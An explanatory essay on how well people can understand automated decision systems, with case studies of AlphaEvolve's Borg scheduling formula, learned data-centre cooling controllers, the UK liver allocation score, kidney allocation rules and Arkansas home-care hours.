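Filling each machine as tightly as possible worked poorly for Google. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2017), a blog summary of the paper of the same name, explains that tight packing leaves no slack for bursts of activity or for owners who misjudge what their jobs need. Borg's engineers adopted a compromise rule that packed about 5% better. Misjudgement is common, and according to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), users ask for more than they need in over 90% of cases.

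Even comparing two schedulers requires care. *Evaluating job packing in warehouse-scale computing* compares four measures of packing efficiency and argues that the usual measures, such as how long jobs wait in the queue, miss important behaviour. Engineers had trouble predicting what a placement rule would do long before a language model wrote one.

### How AlphaEvolve wrote the scoring function

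AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It grew out of FunSearch, the system that produced c14. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that returns a score. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions and their scores from a database and puts them in a prompt for a language model, which proposes edits. It then tests the edited program, stores it with its score and repeats the process.

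AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of attempts, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions. An engineer can also have a language model grade programs on qualities that are hard to write into a test, such as simplicity, so the search can favour programs that are easier to read.

Novikov and colleagues started their search for Borg from the scoring function that Google was already using. They tested candidates in a simulator of Google's data centres, fed with past snapshots of jobs and machines. The winning function also beat the old one on recent workloads that the search had not used, so Google switched its whole fleet to it. Measurements since then show that it recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 the function had been running for over a year, according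 to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

The function can do only limited harm because it ranks only the machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. A bad formula could waste capacity across the fleet, but it could not send a job to a machine with too little memory. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction", where "correct" means only that the job can run.

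They chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards for its own choices. They report that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. However, they give no figures for the alternative and report no test of whether engineers could predict what the function would do. They do print the function, so readers can try to predict its behaviour themselves.

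### What reading the formula reveals

Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. Then

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the machine with the highest score wins, subject to Borg's other objectives. The scores below are a calculation from the printed formula, not figures from Google. They are for a job that needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory.

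| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| B | 16 | 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.80 | −4.56 |
| C | 40 | 160 GB | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| D | 4 | 16 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 |

The job goes to C. The last two terms of the formula add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of a machine's free processors and memory, and the total rises as the shares become less equal. On B they add up to about 3.5, because the job would use most of the memory and leave 12 processors with only 4 GB between them. The first two terms are small when the job takes little of what is free, so among machines where the shares are about equal, the job goes to the one with the most free capacity.

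An engineer can also use a pocket calculator to work out what would change the decision, which is called a counterfactual explanation. If C had less than about 72 GB of memory free but its 40 processors were still free, the job would go to A.

The engineer can learn more about the strategy by scoring a smaller job. For a job a tenth of the size, A scores −2.10, B −3.62 and C −2.02. The gap between A and C shrinks from 0.8 to 0.08, but B still scores about 1.5 less than A. For small jobs, the score depends mostly on how closely the proportions of the free space match those of the job, and the amount of free space hardly matters.

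It is harder to explain why machine D scores worse than A, since the job would fill D exactly and strand nothing. The c14 program, by contrast, always takes an exact fit. The formula may work partly because it leaves room for bursts of demand, but nothing in the code confirms this guess.

The printed function is only a few lines long, but its variable names can mislead. The code divides what the job needs by what is free, yet the two resulting shares are called "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", which suggests what is left over. Someone who trusted the names would conclude that the formula packs machines tightly, when it favours those with more free capacity.

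The biggest gap is that a reader cannot work out the 0.7% saving from the formula. Every placement changes what is free for the next job, so the saving depends on which jobs arrive, in what order, and on which machines. It also depends on how Borg combines this score with its other objectives. The formula contains none of this information, so a reader cannot tell whether doubling the weight on roominess would save more or less. Novikov and colleagues needed a simulator to find out whether their function worked well. They describe it as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so another company could not tell from the code whether it would save anything.

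### Simpler rules behind evolved programs

Herrmann and Pallez went further and worked out why some of FunSearch's bin-packing programs do well, though these programs pack items with one size instead of two. Besides c14, they examined c12, which FunSearch evolved for bins of capacity 150 and items whose sizes are equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100.

The c12 program is a list of eleven conditions on how much space an item would leave in a bin. Herrmann and Pallez found that most of these conditions could be removed. Their shortened rule puts an item in the fullest bin where it would leave less than 7 units. If there is no such bin, it uses the first bin that would keep more than 21 units, which may be a new one. This rule used exactly as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of the tests and differed by one bin in the rest. The reason for the rule is also clear. No item is smaller than 20 units,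 so a bin with 15 units left can never take another, and c12 avoids leaving unusable space in a bin unless the bin is nearly full.

They had no such luck with c14, which FunSearch evolved for bins of capacity 100 and items that cluster around size 40. Its first step gives each bin the number

$$f = \frac{(b-K)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \frac{b^2}{s^3}$$

where *s* is the size of the item, *b* is the free space in the bin and *K* is the capacity. The program then puts a minus sign in front of this number unless the item fits exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

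These steps can produce odd results. Suppose an item of size 20 arrives and the list contains two bins in use, A and B, followed by a new bin.

| Bin | Free space | Score if A has 30 units free | Score if A has 70 units free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 or 70 | −247 | −58 |
| B | 60 | 158 | −32 |
| New bin | 100 | 63 | 63 |

If A has 30 units free, the item goes into B. If A has 70 free, the program opens a new bin, although A and B both have plenty of room. B is equally full in both cases, but its score depends on how full A is because A comes before it in the list. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody reading the code would guess that, over thousands of items, these quirks produce the threshold of about 20 that Herrmann and Pallez observed. They also warn that their summary of c14, unlike their summary of c12, differs noticeably from what the program does.

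They then wrote a rule with two thresholds for the space left in a bin after an item is added. If some bin would have no more space left than the lower threshold, the rule puts the item in the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise it uses a bin that would have at least the higher threshold left, or opens a new bin if there is none. The table gives the rule's average advantage over the evolved programs and over best fit, the textbook rule that always uses the fullest bin with enough room.

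| Item sizes | Thresholds | Advantage over evolved program | Advantage over best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100, equally likely | 5 and 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Clustered around 40 | 1 and 21 | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

The 0.12% difference is close to a tie. The stronger argument for the two-threshold rule is that people can explain why it works and therefore when it will stop working. The rule needs a long run of items, few of them small. Best fit beat c12 on runs of fewer than 90 items. Herrmann and Pallez had to choose new thresholds for each set of sizes, so their rule is as narrowly tuned as the programs it replaced, but the tuning takes minutes on a laptop. They also concede that knowing in advance that something better than best fit existed may have helped them.

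Neither kind of rule necessarily suits a real data centre. *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026) compares rules for a version of the problem in which jobs leave and the objective is to minimise the total time machines are in use. Never opening a new machine while a running one has room was a promising feature there, but c12 and c14 constantly violate that constraint.

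The Borg function is easier to understand than c14, because each machine's score depends only on that machine and the job. But Novikov and colleagues do not explain why the function produces a saving or under what conditions the saving would disappear, whereas Herrmann and Pallez explained both for c12. Google's engineers can explain why the formula ranked one machine above another, but on the published evidence they know only from measurement that the strategy saves 0.7%.

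### Larger evolved programs

The Borg function is also an easy case because it is short. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's May update, describes AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure. The system has improved the rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory and cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says one chip circuit AlphaEvolve designed was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of Google's AI chips.

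A counterintuitive scheduling rule is more of a worry than a counterintuitive circuit. Engineers can verify that a new circuit computes the same results as the old one, as Novikov and colleagues report that they did for an earlier design, but no comparable check can establish that a scheduling rule will keep saving capacity when the jobs change.

Other companies now face the same question. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) introduced a version of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers, and it went on general sale in July 2026. Google Cloud explains that the customer writes the scoring test and AlphaEvolve writes the code. One customer, FM Logistic, uses an evolved route-planning program in a warehouse in Poland. The program improved routing efficiency by 10.4%. One of its methods, according to Google Cloud, is to return some orders to the common pool so that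 they can be collected later on a route that fits them better. A warehouse manager who knows this can explain why a picker skipped an order, but not what produced the 10.4% improvement.

### Cooling with a learned controller

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and large data centres use water to carry it away. Cooling towers cool the water by letting some of it evaporate outdoors. When the weather is too warm for this to cool the water enough, *chillers*, which are large refrigeration machines, provide the remaining cooling but use much more electricity. Operators control the plant through *set-points*, which are target values for ordinary controls to maintain, such as a water temperature of 45°F (7°C). In most plants, engineers write the rules that determine the set-points.

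In 2016 Google announced that DeepMind's machine learning had cut the energy used for data centre cooling by up to 40%. At that stage the system only made recommendations, and operators decided whether to follow them. Joe Kava of Google told Data Center Knowledge that people could not understand how to optimise a data centre because too many settings interact. But operators did learn from the system, for example, to spread the cooling over more pieces of equipment.

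The operators also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, so Google let the system control the plant directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new version. Every five minutes it collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then chooses the combination predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits. Over nine months its improvement on past performance grew from 12% to about 30%.

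The fullest technical account comes from a later project with the building-equipment company Trane. The project applied a similar algorithm to a university campus and to a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the controller, BCOOLER, which takes in 50 readings and chooses 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers to run. At each step it generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks, trained from different random starts, predict each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 readings that must stay within limits.

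BCOOLER uses the disagreement between the ten networks as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the networks predict 500 kilowatts for one combination and differ by about 10, and predict 490 for another but differ by about 40. Normally the controller adds the disagreement to the prediction, getting 510 and 530, and chooses the first combination because its total is lower. About one time in twenty, it explores by subtracting the disagreement instead. The totals are then 490 and 450, so it becomes more likely to try the second. An operator who sees a strange setting may therefore be seeing the controller explore.

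To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues let BCOOLER and Trane's rules control each plant on alternate days for three months. They excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These figures are smaller than Google's for its own data centres, but alternating days gives better evidence than a comparison with past performance, which may also reflect other changes to the plant. Trane had also tuned its rules before the trial, which made them harder to improve on.

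*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also declines to count Google's own data-centre system as reinforcement learning until a public primary source confirms that it is, while *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) does count it. Either way, neural networks make the predictions and a search picks the settings, so the label matters little to an operator. The 2024 review also lists later systems of this kind, including one that the Canadian telephone company TELUS developed with the Vector Institute, a research centre, to cool its network sites.

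### What the engineers could explain

The accuracy of an early version of BCOOLER's model hid a serious fault. Trane's rules had produced many of the same settings repeatedly, so the networks could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the demand for cooling, without using the settings. This made the model useless for control, because the controller has to compare settings.

Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and watching the prediction, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They drew up a few dozen relationships they expected from physics and past data. For example, two chillers should use more energy than one when demand is low, but the early model's prediction did not change at all when they changed the number of chillers. They then cut the list of readings from 176 to 50 and trained the networks only on data from days when BCOOLER was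 in control, although they had about ten times as much data from Trane's rules. Some of these changes made the ordinary accuracy score worse. From then on, they decided whether to deploy a model mainly by how well it matched the expected relationships.

The engineers learned something about the strategy from these tests, though they still could not read the networks. They could predict which way the model would respond to certain changes and reject a model that responded wrongly, but the tests cover only relationships that somebody thought to write down.

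The engineers later found other parts of the strategy by comparing BCOOLER's choices with those of Trane's rules. BCOOLER often ran the cooling towers harder to further cool the water that carries heat away from the chillers. This uses more energy at the towers but saves a larger amount at the chillers. Trane's rules kept the water's temperature fixed in the cases that Luo and colleagues plotted. Google operator Dan Fuenffinger had described something similar in 2018, when he told Gamble and Gao that it was surprising to see Google's system use winter weather to produce colder water than normal.

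BCOOLER also discovered how to compensate for an inaccurate sensor. At one site, where the water supply had an upper limit of 45°F, it set a chiller to 47°F. The chiller's sensor read 2°F too high, so this setting delivered water at 45°F, within the limit. An engineer who knew only the limit and the setting would have thought BCOOLER was violating the limit.

These are good explanations, because known physics supports them and operators can use them elsewhere. They are also general and were made after the fact. They explain why colder water saves energy, but not why the networks ranked one temperature above another a degree away on a particular afternoon. Luo and colleagues could not fully explain their own results either. They suggest three possible reasons why BCOOLER's savings grew during the trial: more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather. They had no time to test how much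 each of their repairs had contributed.

Staff at Google still have to watch the data-centre system to understand what it is doing. In Google's *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a podcast episode from early 2025, the engineer Peter Pellerzi describes watching it turn down a chiller and wondering, "what is it doing?" After a while the system raised the fan and pump speeds slightly and produced the same cooling with less power. Pellerzi explains that it uses weather forecasts and was preparing for conditions two hours ahead. His explanation is probably right, but he works on construction and says he is not an expert in the AI, and nobody in the episode checks whether the forecast caused the change.

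### Hard limits around an opaque controller

Google began using the controller before it understood it. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, most of which don't depend on anyone understanding the networks. The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's local controls then check the instructions against their own limits. If the system breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state, and operators can return to the old rules at any time.

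BCOOLER had similar protections. Trane's rules ran each plant until a building operator switched control to BCOOLER. If BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or produced no permitted action, the rules automatically took over again. Google's team and Trane could each turn it off if its choices made them uneasy, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

Some of the limits gave stronger protection than others. BCOOLER had 59 limits on its settings, which ordinary code could guarantee by checking each setting before sending it. Another 24 limits applied to later readings, such as the water temperature a few minutes afterwards. The controller could keep to these only if the networks' predictions were right, so the operators were relying on the part of the system they understood least. As a precaution, BCOOLER added the networks' disagreement to its predictions when it checked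 these limits. It satisfied them about as often as Trane's rules did.

Luo and colleagues found the limits harder to write down than they had expected. Building managers could look at a situation and tell whether something was wrong, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. One temperature limit became a nested formula involving six other quantities. Some limits conflicted and left no permitted action. The engineers also had to relax some limits after noticing that these prevented BCOOLER from taking sensible actions that Trane's rules produced.

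The team gave up on using the networks to decide how many chillers to run, because the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead and a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours. The operators went back to hand-written rules, which they could read.

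## Organ allocation: published scores and rules that defer to people

Trane's operators could read the hand-written rules they went back to, but operators can miss the effects of a rule even when they can read it. Since 2018 the UK has ranked patients for many of its donor livers with a formula simple enough for outsiders to rebuild as a web page, but the people who ran it seem not to have grasped how badly it treated young adults.

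### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

NHS Blood and Transplant runs organ donation for the UK's health service. Until 2018 it offered livers to transplant centres region by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need. The National Liver Offering Scheme then introduced a national ranking of patients by *Transplant Benefit Score*. The score is how long a patient is expected to live over the next five years with the liver on offer, minus how long they are expected to live over the same period without a transplant.

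NHS Blood and Transplant's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into the score. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, several blood tests and, for liver cancer, the number and size of the tumours. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes.

A survival model turns these facts into a prediction. It starts from a baseline curve, which gives the share of patients still alive at each time *t*, and raises or lowers the curve according to a weighted sum of the new patient's facts:

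$$S(t) = S_0(t)^{\exp(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}$$

Here *S*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline curve, each *x* is a fact and each *w* is its weight. The area under the curve is the expected time alive, so the score is the area between two curves over five years:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 \bigl[S_{\text{with}}(t) - S_{\text{without}}(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

Patients with liver cancer have their own baseline curves and weights, which makes four models altogether.

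A liver from an adult who has suffered brain-stem death goes first to patients on the super-urgent list and then to several other small groups, including some children. If nobody in those groups takes it, a computer picks one of two waiting lists at random, with a nine in ten chance of picking the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer. It then removes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, applies rules about blood groups and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. The patient's transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer. If it declines, the offer passes to the next patient. After seven refusals related to the donor or the organ, every centre gets the offer at once.

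One time in ten, the computer randomly selects a second list, which ranks patients with other problems, such as unbearable itching, by waiting time. A patient with the highest score in the country can therefore miss a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 4,419 livers that went to the first list and 491 that went to the second, which is the intended split. For livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, the local centre chooses the patient and need not use the score.

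Anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team put a working calculator on the web. A doctor can use it to change one blood test result and see how the score changes, the method Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But the policy document lists the facts used in the score without their weights, and in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) seven patient groups complained that the weights were "not clear". A statistician could examine the formula, but most patients could not have worked out their own scores from the official description.

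### What the five-year limit hides

The two patients below are invented, and so are all their numbers.

| | Patient A, aged 28 | Patient B, aged 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years without a transplant, out of the next five | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Expected years with a transplant, out of the next five | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| **Score** | **1.9** | **3.6** |
| Expected years without a transplant, no limit | 3 | 1 |
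| Expected years with a transplant, no limit | 35 | 14 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **32** | **13** |

Patient B gets the liver, although patient A would gain more than twice as many years from it. The score excludes survival after the fifth year, so a patient who would live another 35 years scores almost the same as one who would live another 14. A would overtake B only if A became so ill that A's expected survival without a transplant fell below 0.9 years.

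The limit also changes what the score measures. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the next five years with a transplant. This figure hardly varies, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how soon each patient would die without a transplant. Yet the main argument for the new score had been that it would also reflect how much each patient stood to gain.

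A reasonable argument for giving B the liver is that B will probably die before another suitable one arrives, while A may live long enough to get the next. Deaths on the waiting list have also fallen since the scheme began, and death rates have evened out across age groups. These are arguments for ranking by urgency, but the working group that recommended the score in 2014 had been asked for a system that also gave the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

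Real patients show the same pattern. Researchers including Harrison ran the score on the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease who had attended Edinburgh's transplant unit since 2002 and were ill enough to join the list. They added synthetic data to represent such patients more fully. On the UK's older severity index, patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49. The table gives median predictions in days, out of a maximum of 1,826.

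| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the difference in scores comes from the first row. Younger patients may survive longer without a transplant, but the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data could also have distorted the survival predictions. Some older patients scored high enough to expect an offer even though they were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list.

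### Why the weights did not reveal it

A patient group identified the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme started. Narayanan and colleagues quote its response to the official consultation, which warned that a five-year cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. The group could see this without knowing the weights, by considering what the formula would predict and who would lose as a result.

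Someone who studied only the weights could easily have missed the scheme's effect on young patients. Age makes death without a transplant more likely, so a weight for age in the waiting-list model looks medically justified, and the five-year cap isn't a weight. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the quantity a system predicts often matters more for fairness than the facts it uses, but public explanations of the liver scheme focused on the facts. The developers chose five years because they had data for that period but not for longer ones. In a 2024 paper, they discussed the cap as a limitation but did not mention its effect on young patients.

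The testing before launch was thorough in other ways. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes building the survival models from past registrations, then simulating who in a separate group of patients would have received livers if patients were ranked by need, by survival after a transplant or by the combined score. The simulations counted deaths on the waiting list and years of life, but these totals can look good even when one age group does badly.

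### Cancer patients with implausible scores

The second fault was harder to find. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, drew attention to scores that made no medical sense. The formula could predict that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who didn't have cancer.

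Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patient without cancer can expect to live 1.5 years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, which gives a score of 3. If a doctor changes only the entry for cancer, the program switches to the other two models. These might predict 2.5 years without a transplant and 4.3 with one, and the score would fall to 1.8, as though the tumour made it safer to wait.

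Each set of weights could look sensible on its own, because the two sets came from different groups of patients. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a May 2020 paper by NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians, reports that one group comprised 3,859 registrations of patients without cancer, from 2006 to 2012, and the other 660 registrations of patients with cancer, from 2009 to 2012. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Someone had to put the same patient through both sets of models to find the fault, because comparing individual weights would not expose it.

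By November 2019, the health service's own monitors were already worried about how few livers the scheme was offering to patients with cancer. The statisticians then recalculated the weights from newer records and showed the resulting scores to a working group, which found that they matched clinical opinion for patients with cancer but not for the others. The health service did not start using new weights until October 2022. In May 2023, it set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. It is easy to change one number in a formula like this, which nobody could do with BCOOLER's networks, but it was hard to know which number to change.

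Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, replied to the letter from hospitals in Leeds and London. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' article, they pointed out that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That would justify a low priority for some of these patients, but it would not explain why a tumour should lengthen the same person's predicted survival.

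### The health service's reply and the review

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She learned how much her age counted against her by using Harrison's calculator.

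Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The health service denied a similar claim about people under 40, saying that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in the previous three financial years, and another 285 by other routes.

These figures refute the claim that it was impossible, but they do not show whether young patients had a fair chance, which also depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were. About two thirds of the young adults who got a liver did so without the score, some of them probably through centres that could choose their own patients. According to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, the BBC reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than people over 60.

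The health service has since reviewed the scheme. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, describes the draft recommendations in *NLOS*, its response of September 2025. They include a simpler score based on need, an end to using age as an unadjusted factor, an appeals process and an official calculator. The charity also objects that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. In December, Manas (2025), the health service's medical director for transplantation, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the letter about implausible scores.

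### When to take a kidney off the list

Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were not transplanted. Many were probably usable at first but deteriorated while officials looked for someone to accept them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) studied whether readable rules could identify such kidneys early.

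When a kidney becomes available, a national system ranks compatible patients. The local organ procurement organisation, which handles the donation, offers the kidney to each patient's transplant centre in turn. If the organisation expects the kidney to become unusable before anyone accepts it, it can place the kidney *out of sequence* with a patient lower on the list. This may save the kidney, but it bypasses people who were entitled to an earlier offer. Researchers have also found social and economic differences between patients who receive these kidneys and those who don't.

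Pollack and colleagues used their models to predict whether anyone in the first 100 places on the list would accept a kidney. They chose 100 because about 90% of accepted kidneys were accepted within those places. About 58% of the kidneys that nobody in the first 100 accepted were discarded.

A prediction does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. The researchers gave a cost of 1 to keeping a kidney on the list when nobody near the top would take it, and a cost of β to taking it off the list when somebody would have. If *p* is the chance of an early acceptance, then keeping the kidney on the list has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and taking it off has an expected cost of β*p*. Keeping it is at least as good when

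$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

The study mainly uses β = 0.5, which puts the threshold at two thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance of an early acceptance would therefore leave the list, since keeping it has an expected loss of 0.4 and removing it 0.3. The choice of β is a judgement about fairness to the people at the top of the list and cannot be derived from the data.

### Two readable models and an arbitrator

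The first model is a single *decision tree*, a series of questions about the donor and the kidney, such as whether a blood measure is above some level. The answers determine which of the tree's endpoints applies to the kidney. The second model began as a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many trees and is too large to read. Pollack and colleagues reduced it to 80 if-then rules. A kidney may match several of these rules or none.

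Each endpoint and each rule comes with a range for the share of similar kidneys that were accepted early. The researchers calculated these ranges, at 99% confidence, from 21,573 kidneys that they had not used to build the models. A model *certifies* an action only if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold; otherwise it *abstains*. When a kidney matches several of the forest's rules, the model uses a single range from the lowest end of their ranges to the highest, so it certifies an action only if every matching rule supports it.

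A procedure called the Arbitrator combines the two results. It recommends an action if both models certify it, or if one certifies it and the other abstains. If both abstain, or if they certify opposite actions, it defers the kidney to individual review.

The data covered 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to June 2025, leaving out the years the pandemic disrupted most. The final test used 21,574 of them. For comparison, Pollack and colleagues used XGBoost, a program that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It predicts well, but people can't follow how it reaches a result.

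| What the two readable models did | Kidneys | Share | Arbitrator's accuracy | XGBoost's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both certified the same action | 17,121 | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree certified | 1,689 | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the reduced forest certified | 1,371 | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 1,393 | 6.5% | none | 70.4% |

The Arbitrator decided 93.5% of cases with rules a clinician could read. Its overall accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost, and its average cost was 9.1% higher. About two thirds of the extra cost came from the kidneys that only one model certified.

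XGBoost also took the place of the human reviewers, so no clinician looked at the deferred kidneys, and the Arbitrator's overall figures include XGBoost's decisions on them. The study used past records and placed no kidneys. Nobody yet knows whether people would do better or worse than 70.4% on the deferred cases.

### Confident about a group, unsure about a kidney

The table also shows that the Arbitrator did not defer the hardest cases. XGBoost did better on the deferred kidneys than on those that only one model had certified. When the tree alone certified an action, the Arbitrator was right only 56.5% of the time, yet it did not defer those kidneys. Pollack and colleagues suggest that their outcomes may be hard to predict, while a more complex model can predict the outcomes of some of the deferred ones.

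At one endpoint of the tree, which covers a certain kind of middling kidney, the range for early acceptance runs from 49.9% to 66.3%. The whole range is below the two-thirds threshold, so the tree certifies that the kidney should leave the list, although at least half of such kidneys probably found an early taker. The 99% confidence applies to the group's average and does little to predict what will happen to the next kidney. If the clinicians had set β at 1, the threshold would have been 50%, which falls within the range, and the tree would have abstained.

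The same endpoint covers only kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it can never apply to a new kidney. A clinician can see this immediately by reading the rule, but would find it much harder to see in an XGBoost model. Dates matter because early acceptance fell from about 72% of kidneys in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025.

Readable rules also let people check the strategy without checking every decision. After the researchers merged some of the tree's endpoints, the two models had a total of 113 rules that certified actions. The researchers asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to compare these rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight takes certain kidneys off the list when the donor's creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, is very high. Recent studies suggest that injured kidneys can do as well as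 others after a transplant, so the rule may reflect an outdated reluctance to accept them. This was a trial of the idea, since the agent chose the research and set its own criteria, and clinicians have not yet verified its conclusions.

The rules still only describe past practice at transplant centres. They predict whether somebody will accept a kidney, not whether the transplant would succeed. Some are only proxies for a medical reason. For example, a rule about donors under 65 cm tall may really be about donors under two years old.

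The models also cannot predict what happens after a kidney leaves the list, because the researchers excluded donors whose kidneys had gone out of sequence. The Arbitrator flagged 1,920 (70.1%) of the 2,738 discarded kidneys of reasonable quality. Pollack and colleagues treat this as a sign of how many could have been saved, but the study does not test whether anyone would have accepted them. The Arbitrator would also have removed from the list about 2,400 kidneys that somebody near the top would have accepted.

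The rules would help a reviewer least with the deferred kidneys. In 350 of these cases, the two models certified opposite actions, so the reviewer could at least compare the rules that disagreed. In the other 1,043, both models abstained, and the reviewer would have to decide while the kidney deteriorated.

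## Welfare: home-care hours in Arkansas and fraud checks in Amsterdam

A reviewer with a deferred kidney would have some rules to look at, but the nurses who assessed disabled people for home care in Arkansas had none, even though the formula that set the hours from 2016 was only 16 printed pages long. Amsterdam later tried hard to avoid that kind of failure when it built a model to flag suspicious benefit applications. Its staff could read the model and tested it for bias, but the city abandoned it after a trial on real applicants.

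### From answers to hours of care

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme that pays for aides to help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing, bathing and eating. It is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until 2013, a nurse from the state's Department of Human Services visited each person, asked roughly 30 questions and decided how many hours of help to grant, according to *ARChoices*, a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued the state. The department then introduced a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but nurses still decided the hours. From January 2016, nurses only asked the questions, and a formula set the hours.

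The formula, known as Resource Utilization Groups, came from interRAI, an international non-profit network of health researchers. It first sorts each person into one of 23 groups, using a flowchart of conditions on about 60 of the answers. Some of these answers are ratings from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent) for activities such as eating or turning over in bed, and others record diagnoses, treatments and symptoms. Everyone in a group then gets the same number of hours, which the department itself had chosen.

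Hours therefore change only when someone moves to another group. Suppose one branch of the flowchart separates people rated 4 or more for eating from everyone else. A person whose rating rises from 3 to 4 may gain many hours, while someone who gets much worse and goes from 4 to 6 gains none. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, found that a single point on one rating changed some people's care by dozens of hours a month. He also found that an assessor had recorded no foot problems for a person who was missing a foot.

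### What people lost and what nurses could tell them

The state made the change because officials thought nurses' discretion invited favouritism, and because the federal government had approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains. Some people got more hours under the formula.

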